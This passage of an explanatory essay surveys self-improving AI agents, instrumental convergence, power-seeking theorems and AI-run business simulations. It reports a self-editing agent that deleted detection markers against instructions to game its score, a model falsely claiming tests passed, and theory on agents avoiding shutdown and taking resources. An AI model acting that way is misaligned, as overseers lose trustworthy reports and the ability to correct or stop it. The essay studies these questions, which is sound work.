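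The version in which the starting agent makes all the edits is the fairest test of whether it helps for agents to get better at editing themselves. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so well over half of the gain didn't depend on agents getting better at this. The remaining 11 points suggest that it did help. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% in the simpler version, which also suggests that it helped. But some of the advantage may come from using more computation, since a full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run of the simpler version cost about $10,000.

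The redesigned agents also worked with other models, though not always much better than the starting agent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence of general improvement, but the Polyglot result is weak evidence, and some of the changes to that agent may have made up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

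### An agent that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also had the system work on a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. During long tasks, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as ordinary text, without using the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

To measure invented tool use, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program counted an invented result. One line of agents scored 1.67 out of a possible 2.0 with honest methods, such as removing invented tool use from the text.

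Another agent reached a score of 2.0 after only two edits. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent results, but the scoring program could no longer detect it. EURISKO's heuristic H59 had raised its own score in a similar way.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and they found that such tricks were more common when the code was visible. But the markers were in code that the agents could edit. Requiring a proof that the edit raised the score would not have prevented this, because the edit did raise the score. A Gödel machine that maximized a badly chosen score would have the same problem.

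### Judging an agent by its descendants

A test of coding ability may also be a poor guide to which agent will produce the best successors. One agent may score well but leave little room for improvement, while another may score badly but have code that is easy to build on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore judge an agent by its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. They add up the results of every agent in the clade:

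estimated promise = tests passed / (tests passed + tests failed).

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests, and its three children pass 24 of 60 each. Together, A and its children form a clade that has passed 102 of 240 tests, or 42.5%. Agent B passes only 24 tests, but its three children pass 33 each, so its clade has passed 123 of 240, or 51.3%. Although A has the higher score of its own, the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on B because B's clade has done better. The choice is partly random, especially when there are few results.

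The program also decides after each test whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one. It can stop testing an agent that keeps failing, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine has to finish a whole batch of tests.

Wang and colleagues tested how well different measures predicted the best score among an agent's descendants, leaving out results that would have made the prediction circular. On 60 SWE-bench problems, the clade measure had a correlation of 0.78 with that score, compared with 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's measure, when agents with more test results counted for more. Without this weighting, the correlations were much closer, at 0.51 and 0.41.

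The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 problems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of only two problems. The difference in computing time was clearer, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231. In a longer run on all 500 problems, the Huxley-Gödel Machine improved an agent from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 problems from a related benchmark that the search hadn't used, the improved agent scored 40.1% and the original 34.8%. The improved agent beat SWE-agent, the best agent designed by people, by one problem when both used GPT-5 mini.

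Wang and colleagues also proved that a program given the exact promise of each clade could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that the program can repeat its tests, that proofs use no resources and that every edit uses the same amount. These assumptions remove most of what made Schmidhuber's problem difficult. The actual program also has only an estimate of each clade's promise.

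Both studies relied on SWE-bench Verified, which later turned out to be flawed. OpenAI published an audit in February 2026 and said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, models had seen some of the problems during training. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems that OpenAI examined, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500, also had tests that rejected correct solutions.

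The audit makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, but it casts less doubt on comparisons between two agents that use the same model and face the same faulty tests. One agent could still score higher by getting the model to recall a solution it had seen, so results on other benchmarks are important. Wang and colleagues' agent scored 27.0% on SWE-bench-Live Lite, a more recent set of problems. The previous best was 24.7%.

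### Editing the procedure that proposes edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 proposes improvements by following instructions that people wrote specifically for coding and that never change. The system relies on improvements in an agent's coding also making it better at editing itself. That wouldn't work for an agent that writes poetry, because getting better at poetry wouldn't improve its programming.

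*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the code that does the task and the code that proposes changes into one program and lets the program edit both. The starting version has very simple instructions. It receives the location of its code, past results and the number of cycles remaining, and it has to modify the code but can choose any part.

This system improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot without instructions designed for coding, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. It also worked on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and on writing the reward function used to train a simulated robot. The table gives median results from five runs on test problems.

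| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with editing procedure fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The gain on paper decisions is exaggerated because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. Part of the improvement came from learning how to submit an answer. The difference between hyperagents and the customised Darwin Gödel Machine could also be due to chance. Hyperagents did at least as well without anyone rewriting the editing procedure for each task, which is useful, though less dramatic than it looks in the table.

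The strongest evidence that the editing procedure improved comes from a test on a new task. After practice on paper decisions and robot rewards, the evolved procedure had to develop agents that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. It produced large gains, while the original procedure made little or no progress in 50 cycles. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues traced nearly all of the benefit to the code that proposes changes, which had acquired features such as a lasting memory and a way to track performance. The system had therefore used redesign to gain some of the other ways to improve.

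### AlphaEvolve and the cost of training its model

These programs changed the software around a language model. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, also improved some of the computing used to train Gemini, the model it runs on. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores each version. Gemini models propose edits, and AlphaEvolve runs the edited programs and bases further proposals on the best ones (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

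Training Gemini involves multiplying very large tables of numbers, which the computer divides into blocks. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the blocks, which made the multiplication 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Another AlphaEvolve program, for assigning jobs to machines, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

Engineers chose these problems, defined success and put the results into use. The search did replace much of their work on the multiplication problem, cutting the time from months to days. The faster operation lets Google train the next model slightly more cheaply, but it doesn't change how Gemini reasons. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say the feedback loop takes months.

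### How much of the agent changed?

The table shows what each system could change in its main version and what decided whether a change survived.

| System | Could change | Stayed fixed | Basis for keeping a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All of its software | The initial hardware | A proof of higher expected utility |
| Gödel Agent | Its running code, including the code for making changes | The language models, the goal and the scoring | The model's judgment, with access to test scores |
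| Darwin Gödel Machine | The coding agent's tools and workflow | The models, the proposal step, the choice of parents and the benchmark | Still able to edit code; scores guide later choices |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The coding agent's tools and workflow | The models, the search method and the benchmark | The results of the agent and its descendants |
| Hyperagents | The code for tasks and for proposing changes | The models, the choice of parents and the tests | Test scores, with an archive |
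| AlphaEvolve | Parts of programs that people selected | The scoring function and the marked limits | Scores, followed by engineers' decisions |

The coding agents changed their scaffold and left the model's parameters alone (Σ and θ in the notation of Ren and colleagues' survey). The survey also describes Live-SWE-Agent, which goes further by changing its tools while still working on a problem, but it too changes only its scaffold. Because the language model did most of the reasoning in these systems, both in solving the problems and in writing the edits, the agents redesigned how they used the model's reasoning much more than the reasoning itself.

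These changes could still make a large difference, but they may matter less when the model is better. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its agent's score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. With GPT-5 mini, it raised the score on a sample of the problems from 40% to 53%. The runs had different budgets, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that newer models can manage with simpler scaffolds on current coding benchmarks.

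People also gave these agents the task of improving and decided what counted as success. Hyperagents could in principle also edit their tests and their method of choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept both fixed in the main experiments and report only preliminary results from letting the system change how it chooses parents. They say their results don't establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

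A Gödel machine can even change its utility function, but only if it first proves that the change is better according to the current one. A system that relies on tests has no such protection, so its designers have to keep the test out of its reach. But then the system can't improve the test if the test turns out to be flawed, as SWE-bench Verified did.

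## What do extra resources add?

With extra money, the lorry planner can buy information as well as a faster computer. For example, it can pay for a drop test on a new type of crate, or for an afternoon's advice from someone who has packed glass for twenty years. With extra time, it can think more and make more enquiries.

An agent can also gain from its position, meaning the choices still open to it. In the earlier choice between options A and B, learning which case held was worth 2, because the agent could switch to B in the bad case. If it had already signed a contract for A, the same information would have been worth nothing. Staying free to choose is therefore worth 2 to an agent that expects to learn which case holds before it must decide.

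To put this generally, let F(R) be the set of plans that an agent can carry out with resources *R*, and let U(p) be the expected payoff of plan *p*. The best the agent can do is

V(R) = max U(p), over all plans *p* in F(R),

and additional resources *r* are worth V(R + r) − V(R), minus their price. If storing them is free, they can't lower V, because every old plan is still available. Like Good's theorem about free information, this holds for an agent that always picks the best plan. An agent that chooses badly can do worse with more money, for example by filling a warehouse with goods that nobody buys.

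### From money to a better decision

Money improves a loading plan only if the planner spends it on something that affects the plan, and some purchases help much more than others. Suppose the planner has $600, enough for either a faster computer that would prevent $3 of breakages per load or expert advice that would prevent $5. Over 250 loads, the planner would gain $150 from the computer or $650 from the advice, after subtracting the price.

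Bostrom describes better technology, at its simplest, as a more efficient way of turning inputs into valued outputs. Its downsides, he says, include the effort of learning to use it and fitting it in with existing tools. A resource's value therefore depends on what the agent can already do with it. A computer with eight processors adds little if the planner's packing program can use only one.

### An agent that wants 32 paperclips

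Even an agent with a modest goal can find a use for extra resources. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it still can't be certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it can use more resources to keep checking.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the batch, and each check has a 90% chance of finding the fault so that the agent can fix it. The first check raises the probability of success from 99% to 99.9%, the second to 99.99% and the third to 99.999%. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. If checking uses nothing the agent values and the agent has no better option, it will keep checking and acquiring the means to check. But if each check uses resources that the agent values as much as a 0.1-point rise in the probability of success, it will check once and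 stop.

Bostrom makes a similar argument about a superintelligence that cares only about one small region of space. It could use matter from elsewhere to build defences around the region and computers that work out how best to use it. He expects that an agent with mature technology would need very little effort to acquire such resources, since a single self-reproducing space probe could eventually bring back the resources of many star systems. Discounting the future wouldn't necessarily stop the expansion. If the agent planned to launch a probe in 100 million years, both the benefits and the effort of launching it would count for almost nothing today.

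The conclusion depends on that low cost. Bostrom grants that an agent may often do better not to invest in resources if it lacks the technology to acquire them cheaply or convert them into something useful. Competitors can also take all the resources before the agent starts. The lorry planner faces all these limits. Its tenth computer costs as much as its first, it may have no program that can use ten, and other firms may already have rented every warehouse near the port.

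### Taking resources from a region the agent ignores

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the case for acquiring resources into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, and region *i* is in some state sᵢ. At each step the agent allocates resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The allocation determines which actions are possible, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent stops, its utility is the sum

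U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent is indifferent to a region if Uᵢ is the same whatever state the region is in. Regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. In the model, these can include technology, which makes further actions possible.

A small example adapted from the paper has two four-bit regions, Home and Field. Home starts as 0000 and Field as 1111. The agent starts with no energy. It can burn a bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy, and it can use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. It gets one point for every 1 in Home at the end.

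If the agent doesn't use Field, it has to burn two of Home's bits to change the other two, and it scores 2. If it burns all four bits in Field, it can change all four in Home and score 4. Its score doesn't depend on anything in Field, including anyone who might live there, so the best strategy is to burn all of Field.

We now change one assumption and make each 1 that remains in Field worth *w* points. The table shows the agent's best score for different numbers of burned Field bits.

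| Field bits burned | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Two | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Four | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The agent leaves Field alone at 0.6 but burns everything there at 0.4, even though it still cares about Field. Its choice changes at 0.5, where Field's four bits are together worth the two points the agent could gain in Home by burning them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a general version. Suppose the agent can extract resources from a region without permanently losing other resources, just as solar panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. If using the extracted resources elsewhere would raise the agent's utility by more than any change to the region could lower it, every optimal strategy extracts resources there.

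The agent may still change a region it cares about. If Field started as 1100 and each 1 there was worth 0.6, the agent would keep the 1s and burn both 0s, so a resident who wanted the 0s would lose them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also use the model to answer the suggestion that powerful AI systems would prefer to trade with people. In the model, the agent trades only as long as it gets more by trading than by taking.

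In 1956, the economist Herbert Simon proposed an agent that accepts any plan that meets a threshold instead of looking for the best one. With a threshold of 2 points, such an agent could leave Field alone in the first version of the example. But burning Field also meets the threshold, so the agent might still burn it.

The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model always finds the best strategy, however long the calculation, so extra resources let it do more but can't help it think better. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they could represent computing power only crudely, for instance with an agent that acts once every hundred turns until it obtains a certain resource. They suggest a model of bounded agents might reveal further incentives, such as an incentive to acquire computing power. The theorems therefore support the claim that resources help an agent act, but give much less support to the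 claim that resources improve its decisions. The theorems also don't show when a bounded agent would discover that a region was worth using.

### What optimal policies do for most reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, studied an agent's position more than its material resources. They kept the environment the same and worked out the best way to act in it for many different goals. The environment is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action sets the probabilities of the agent's next state. A reward function *R* represents a goal by giving every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

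They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which they measure by

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\* is the most reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in *s* and can't affect that reward. The fraction at the front converts a total into an average per step, and E averages over a chosen collection of reward functions.

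Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent's power is 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can move to either of two permanent states, it picks the better one, and its power is 2/3. With three, its power is 3/4.

The main theorems use symmetry to compare actions. In a simple example, an agent is at a fork where the left road leads only to village X, while the right road leads to a junction from which it can reach village Y or Z. The agent will stay in its final village forever, and only the average reward over that unlimited future counts. If a reward function makes left better, X has a higher reward than both Y and Z. Swapping the rewards of X and Y then makes right better, so every reward function that favours left has a partner that favours right.

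If the three rewards are 5, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them to the villages. Left is best in the two where X gets the 5, and right is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues call the set of all such rearrangements an orbit. They say an action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, within every orbit, at least as many rearrangements strictly favour that action as strictly favour the alternative.

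"Most" here counts every rearrangement equally, so it doesn't show which goals are likely in practice. Turner and colleagues note that some rearrangements may be far more likely than others. If a designer always assigns the highest reward to X, left is optimal every time.

The theorems apply to many environments in which someone can switch the agent off. Being switched off is a single final state that the agent can't leave, and there are usually many other states where it could end up. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward therefore does best to avoid being switched off. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), strengthened "at least half" of reward functions to "at least three-quarters" in a small example with three alternatives to being switched off. In a game like Pac-Man, the proportion could be far higher.

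Moving to a state with more power is sometimes the worse choice for most goals. In one example, an agent can take a road to a state from which it can eventually reach three final states, or a direct road to two of the same three. The state with three options has a power of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the one with two. But for two-thirds of randomly chosen reward functions, the direct road reaches the best final state, so the other road would be a detour.

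Turner and colleagues also describe a version of power for agents that can't find the optimal policy. Suppose one position gives access to two final states and another gives access to three, but two of those three each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. With random rewards, an agent that knows every action has a power of 2/3 in the first position and 3/4 in the second. An agent that can't find the two rare actions has a power of only 1/2 in the second position, so it is better off in the first. If it learns those actions, its power in the second position rises to 3/4, although its surroundings haven't changed. A bounded agent can therefore gain power by learning as well as by moving to a better position.

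### Gallow's random desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests instrumental convergence by supposing that an agent's basic desires are random. It finds that rational agents would then be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, or give them more choices later. It finds no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as self-improvement and acquiring resources.

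The bias against chance comes from averaging. Suppose an agent has three options, where one guarantees a single outcome and each of the other two leads to one of four equally likely outcomes. If every outcome's value is drawn from the same bell curve, the guaranteed option is best about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. An uncertain option usually mixes good outcomes with bad ones, so its average is less often the highest.

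Acquiring resources often gives an agent more choices but leaves more to chance. A planner that buys a warehouse could later use it in ten different ways, but it can't be sure how any of them will turn out. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that the number of plans to gain power counts in their favor, while their unpredictability counts against them. He had no idea which effect would be larger in the case under discussion.

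Gallow's result weakens any argument that an agent with almost any possible goal would acquire resources. It matters less for an agent whose goal is known. The lorry planner wants crates to arrive intact, and whether it should buy a computer depends on breakages and prices, however rare its goal may be among all possible desires. A trained system's goals aren't random draws, so Gallow's probabilities don't measure how often such a system would seek resources.

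### Thorstad on what agents will actually pursue

Bostrom claims that instrumental goals are useful to many agents and that many agents will pursue them. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) distinguishes these claims from a stronger one, that many agents would pursue such goals so far that humanity would permanently lose control. Arguments for catastrophe need the stronger claim, but Thorstad contends that the theorems mostly support weaker ones. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

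Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume little or nothing about the people who design AI systems. Proving that a good reward function has many bad rearrangements doesn't show that a designer would choose one of them. He also thinks simple models of reward-seeking are a poor guide to agents clever enough to overpower humanity, because such agents might well understand the reasons against doing so.

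Turner and colleagues concede part of this. They caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, that designers try to specify good rewards, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But they expect their main conclusions to extend beyond optimal policies, and say it may be hard to specify rewards without creating harmful incentives. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a chapter extending the theory to learned policies. This addresses the assumption that agents are optimal, but predicting how a particular system will behave still requires knowing what goals its training is likely to produce.

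The model with regions partly addresses the bank robbery objection, since it allows for an agent with other concerns and shows how strong they must be to restrain it. In the model's example, the agent spared Field when it gave Field a weight of 0.6, but not at 0.4. The theorems don't settle what weights trained systems will give such concerns, or how large the gains from ignoring them could become, so the disagreement is now about those two questions.

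*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) offers some evidence that trained systems have competing concerns. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This counts against assuming that a capable system will take a badly worded goal literally. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do if it controlled money and equipment for months.

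An agent can benefit from resources even if none of these larger claims is true. If a drop test costs less than the breakages it prevents, the planner should buy the test, even if the planner would never take anyone else's warehouse.

### AI agents running simulated businesses

Researchers have tested how well language models use money by putting them in charge of simulated businesses. An early test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), had a model run one vending machine. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived. It failed to stock the machine, announced that the business was closing, and then complained by email about fees that continued after the closure. A successor to that test extended the simulation to a full year and added suppliers who work against the agent, according to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026).

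*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a larger business. Each model managed 20 vending machines at factories, offices, housing, shops and campuses for 180 simulated days. It started with 40,000 yuan and empty shelves, and could choose from 1,372 products. Orders normally took three days to reach a shared warehouse. Moving goods between the warehouse and a machine required a visit, which cost 35 yuan per machine per day. The warehouse charged for storage, and goods could expire.

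The simulator drew on six months of sales records from 99 real machines, but Shi and colleagues chose the profit margins and customers' price sensitivity themselves. Each model ran three times at its highest reasoning setting. For comparison, a conventional program predicted demand from the previous 30 days' sales, restocked the machines weekly and adjusted prices by trial and error. The final net assets in the table include cash and unexpired stock, which the simulator valued at its purchase price.

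| Agent | Final net assets (thousand yuan) | Growth per dollar of computing (yuan) | Shelf space in use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.4 | 1,117 | 88.9 |
| Conventional program | 211.0 | – | 64.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.4 | 7,023 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.9 | 31,010 | 82.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.0 | 3,235 | 32.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.5 | 1,920 | 42.3 |

Every run made a profit, so the models were far more reliable than the one that closed its business in 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the conventional program in all three of its runs. The other models' 12 runs all finished below the program, which suggests that a good fixed rule can still make better use of money than most current models can. The order of the weaker models is less certain because each model had only three runs, all in one simulated world, and Kimi K3's results were especially variable.

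DeepSeek earned the most per dollar of computing and GPT-6.1 Sol the least, but an owner who could use only one of them should have chosen GPT. Computing cost about $240 for a GPT run and $3 for a DeepSeek run, while GPT's business grew by about 175,000 yuan more. That is roughly 740 yuan of extra growth for each extra dollar of computing, about a hundred times the dollar's value in yuan. The comparison is between different models, so it doesn't show that either would earn more if it could think for longer.

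Many of the losses came from failing to put resources to good use. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most gross profit per yuan of stock and wasted very little, but its machines were completely empty on a quarter of the days, counting each site's days separately, often while it had suitable goods in the warehouse. In one run, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, including some that weren't selling. It bought 80 more units of one product when 2,158 were already in the warehouse. DeepSeek paid 35 yuan to visit a machine that had earned 5.14 yuan since the previous day's visit, and added only four items.

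The agents couldn't spend their cash on computing or expert advice, so the test measures how well they turned money into profit rather than into better thinking. The only way they could buy information was to stock an unfamiliar product and see whether it sold. They also had a notebook and months of sales records, but their businesses didn't grow faster as the evidence accumulated. Between days 16–45 and days 136–165, average daily growth fell for all five models and in 13 of the 15 runs. DeepSeek earned more gross profit in the later period, but extra storage and visits used up most of the gain. Demand and stock levels had also changed, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the agents learned nothing.

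## How do the routes feed and limit one another?

The lorry planner can use what it gains by one route to improve by another. Its notes on breakages show it which rules to learn. Good rules leave it more time for hard questions, and it can spend some of that time finding a better method. The better method saves crates and therefore money, which can pay for a drop test or a faster computer.

A weakness in one route can also limit the gains from the others. A faster computer helps little if the planner still has to measure every crate by hand, and careful notes don't help if the planner's rules make no use of them. The planner's next improvement should therefore depend on what it has already improved.

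### Omohundro's progression of designs

*Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) describes which abilities are worth having as computing power grows. A fully rational agent would work through every possible future, weight the value of each by its probability, and take the action with the highest average value. With *S* possible observations, *A* possible actions and *N* time steps, the obvious way to do this takes on the order of N·Sᴺ·Aᴺ operations. With two observations and two actions, a computer that does a billion operations a second would take about six hours to plan 20 time steps and about 1,100 years to plan 30.

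Most agents therefore need a decision method that uses fewer computing resources, and Omohundro imagines a fully rational "shaper" that chooses one for them. The shaper considers the programs that fit the available time and memory and picks the one whose actions have the highest expected value, judged by the shaper's goals and beliefs. In slides on the model, Omohundro counts evolution, economies, parents and AI researchers as shapers, along with AI systems that shape themselves.

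The best program for an agent changes as its computing power grows. With almost none, the agent should always do the same thing, which is good enough if food is always to the left and electric shocks are always to the right. With a little more, it can respond to what it senses, as the gut bacterium *E. coli* does when it looks for a good place to live. With more still, it can do simple learning. For example, an agent facing two levers with unknown payoffs can try both for a while and then keep pulling the better one.

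The agent then has enough resources for episodic memory, a record of particular past events, and later for deliberation, which means building a model of its surroundings and reasoning about what to do. Metareasoning comes next and lets the agent manage its time, choose its training and delegate work. The next stage is self-improvement in Omohundro's narrow sense, in which a system can model and redesign all of itself. The progression ends with a fully rational agent, which has no need to redesign its thinking.

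Omohundro adds that weaker systems will be driven to gain resources and improve themselves until they can act on their motives. That doesn't follow from the formula, which describes what a rational shaper would build. A bacterium can be the best design for its budget without being able to work towards a better one. Systems also don't all go through the stages in the same order. A language model, for example, can deliberate at length about a problem but have no record of its earlier work unless its scaffold provides one.

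### Why a richer design can be a waste

Omohundro's slides compare the benefit of extra computing power with the resources it uses. The benefit keeps rising for longer in a complex environment than in a simple one, where it soon levels off, so anything beyond a basic design is wasted.

Suppose the lorry planner can choose among three designs. The table shows what each costs to run per day and how much breakage it prevents, first for a firm that ships identical crates and then for one that ships a different mix every day.

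| Design | Daily cost | Breakage prevented, identical crates | Breakage prevented, mixed crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $1 | $50 | $10 |
| Learned rules | $4 | $50 | $30 |
| Deliberation | $20 | $50 | $60 |

The fixed rule is best for identical crates, with a net gain of $49 a day compared with $30 for deliberation. Deliberation is best for mixed crates, with a net gain of $40 a day. But a planner with only $5 a day can't pay for full deliberation, and $5 worth may produce only a half-finished plan. That planner should use learned rules, which bring a net gain of $26 a day. If it can keep that gain, it can afford deliberation the next day. A cheap improvement can therefore pay for an expensive one that the agent couldn't have bought at first.

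### Compounding

A simple equation describes an agent whose ability helps it improve further. Let *I* be the agent's ability, starting at 1, and let

dI/dt = c · Iʳ.

The left side is how fast ability grows, and *c* is the initial rate, here 0.1 a year. The exponent *r* sets how strongly current ability affects the speed of further improvement. When ability doubles, improvement becomes 2ʳ times as fast, which is about 1.4 times for *r* = 0.5, 2 times for *r* = 1 and 4 times for *r* = 2.

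| Years | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | No finite value |

With *r* = 2, ability grows without bound as year ten approaches. Any real process would hit some limit first, so the equation would stop applying before then.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the same three cases to study AI that helps to improve AI. Below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as technology advances. At exactly 1 it stays constant, and above 1 it rises even if nobody adds more workers or computers. They call this last case self-sustaining acceleration. Crossing the threshold need not bring a sudden change. In the equation above, an agent with *r* = 0.9 is about a thousand times as able after a century, while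 one with *r* = 1.1 reaches infinite growth only at the end of that century.

The exponent combines two effects that can pull in opposite directions. A more able agent is better at finding improvements, but it has already found the easy ones. Cunningham and colleagues write the sum as

r = (effect of past progress on further progress) + (effect of AI ability on further progress) × (effect of progress on AI ability).

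Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

Measuring *r* is difficult, partly because the three columns of the table hardly differ in the first two years. The value of *r* also depends on the units used to measure ability. If ability grows by 10% a year, *r* is 1, but the logarithm of the same ability rises by a fixed amount each year, which gives an *r* of 0. Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. The time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

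AI companies added staff and computers while their models improved, so we can't tell from the trend alone how much the models contributed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that current evaluations measure parts of the loop, but not how better AI research ability affects the productivity of later development.

### One slow step

Suppose the planner spends 80% of its time searching for arrangements and 20% measuring crates. If a new computer makes the search ten times as fast, a job that took 100 minutes takes 8 + 20 = 28, so the whole job is about 3.6 times as fast. Even an instantaneous search would leave 20 minutes of measuring, so the job can never become more than five times as fast. In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

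1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It also helps the planner decide what to improve next. Improving the search has made faster measuring much more valuable. Halving the measuring time on the old computer would have cut the job from 100 minutes to 90, for 11% more jobs a day. With the new computer, the same change cuts the job from 28 minutes to 18, for 56% more.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes such a bottleneck in *When AI builds itself* (2026). As Claude writes more of the company's code, human review has begun to hold up the work.

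The law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but an agent can sometimes change it. The planner could use its fast search to find arrangements that still work if its measurements are slightly wrong, and then measure less. But some inputs are hard to replace. Cunningham and colleagues list human researchers, data, and computing power for experiments and for training as possible bottlenecks in AI research. They report that an attempt to estimate how well researchers can substitute for computing power in experiments was inconclusive.

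A bottleneck can also end an acceleration after it has begun. If a piece of software already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency, no matter how capable the AI becomes. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve become the main limit. Revenue from a better model can relieve some bottlenecks by paying for more chips, but the researchers expect this economic loop to run more slowly.

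### Yudkowsky and Thorstad on the returns to intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", argued for very strong returns in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. He supposed that computers double in speed for every two years of research, and that AI researchers running on those computers take over the work. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. This corresponds to *r* = 2, because researchers who always thought at the same speed would produce growth proportional to *I*, and their rising speed multiplies it by *I* again.

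Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) looks for evidence in human evolution. Our ancestors' brains more than tripled in size over a few million years, even though brains use a great deal of energy. If extra brain tissue had quickly become less useful, natural selection would probably have stopped favoring larger brains. This is some evidence that more intelligence stays useful. It is weaker evidence about *r*, because natural selection didn't get better at designing brains as they improved.

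Yudkowsky's scenario assumes that the same amount of research always produces another doubling. Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find. He cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

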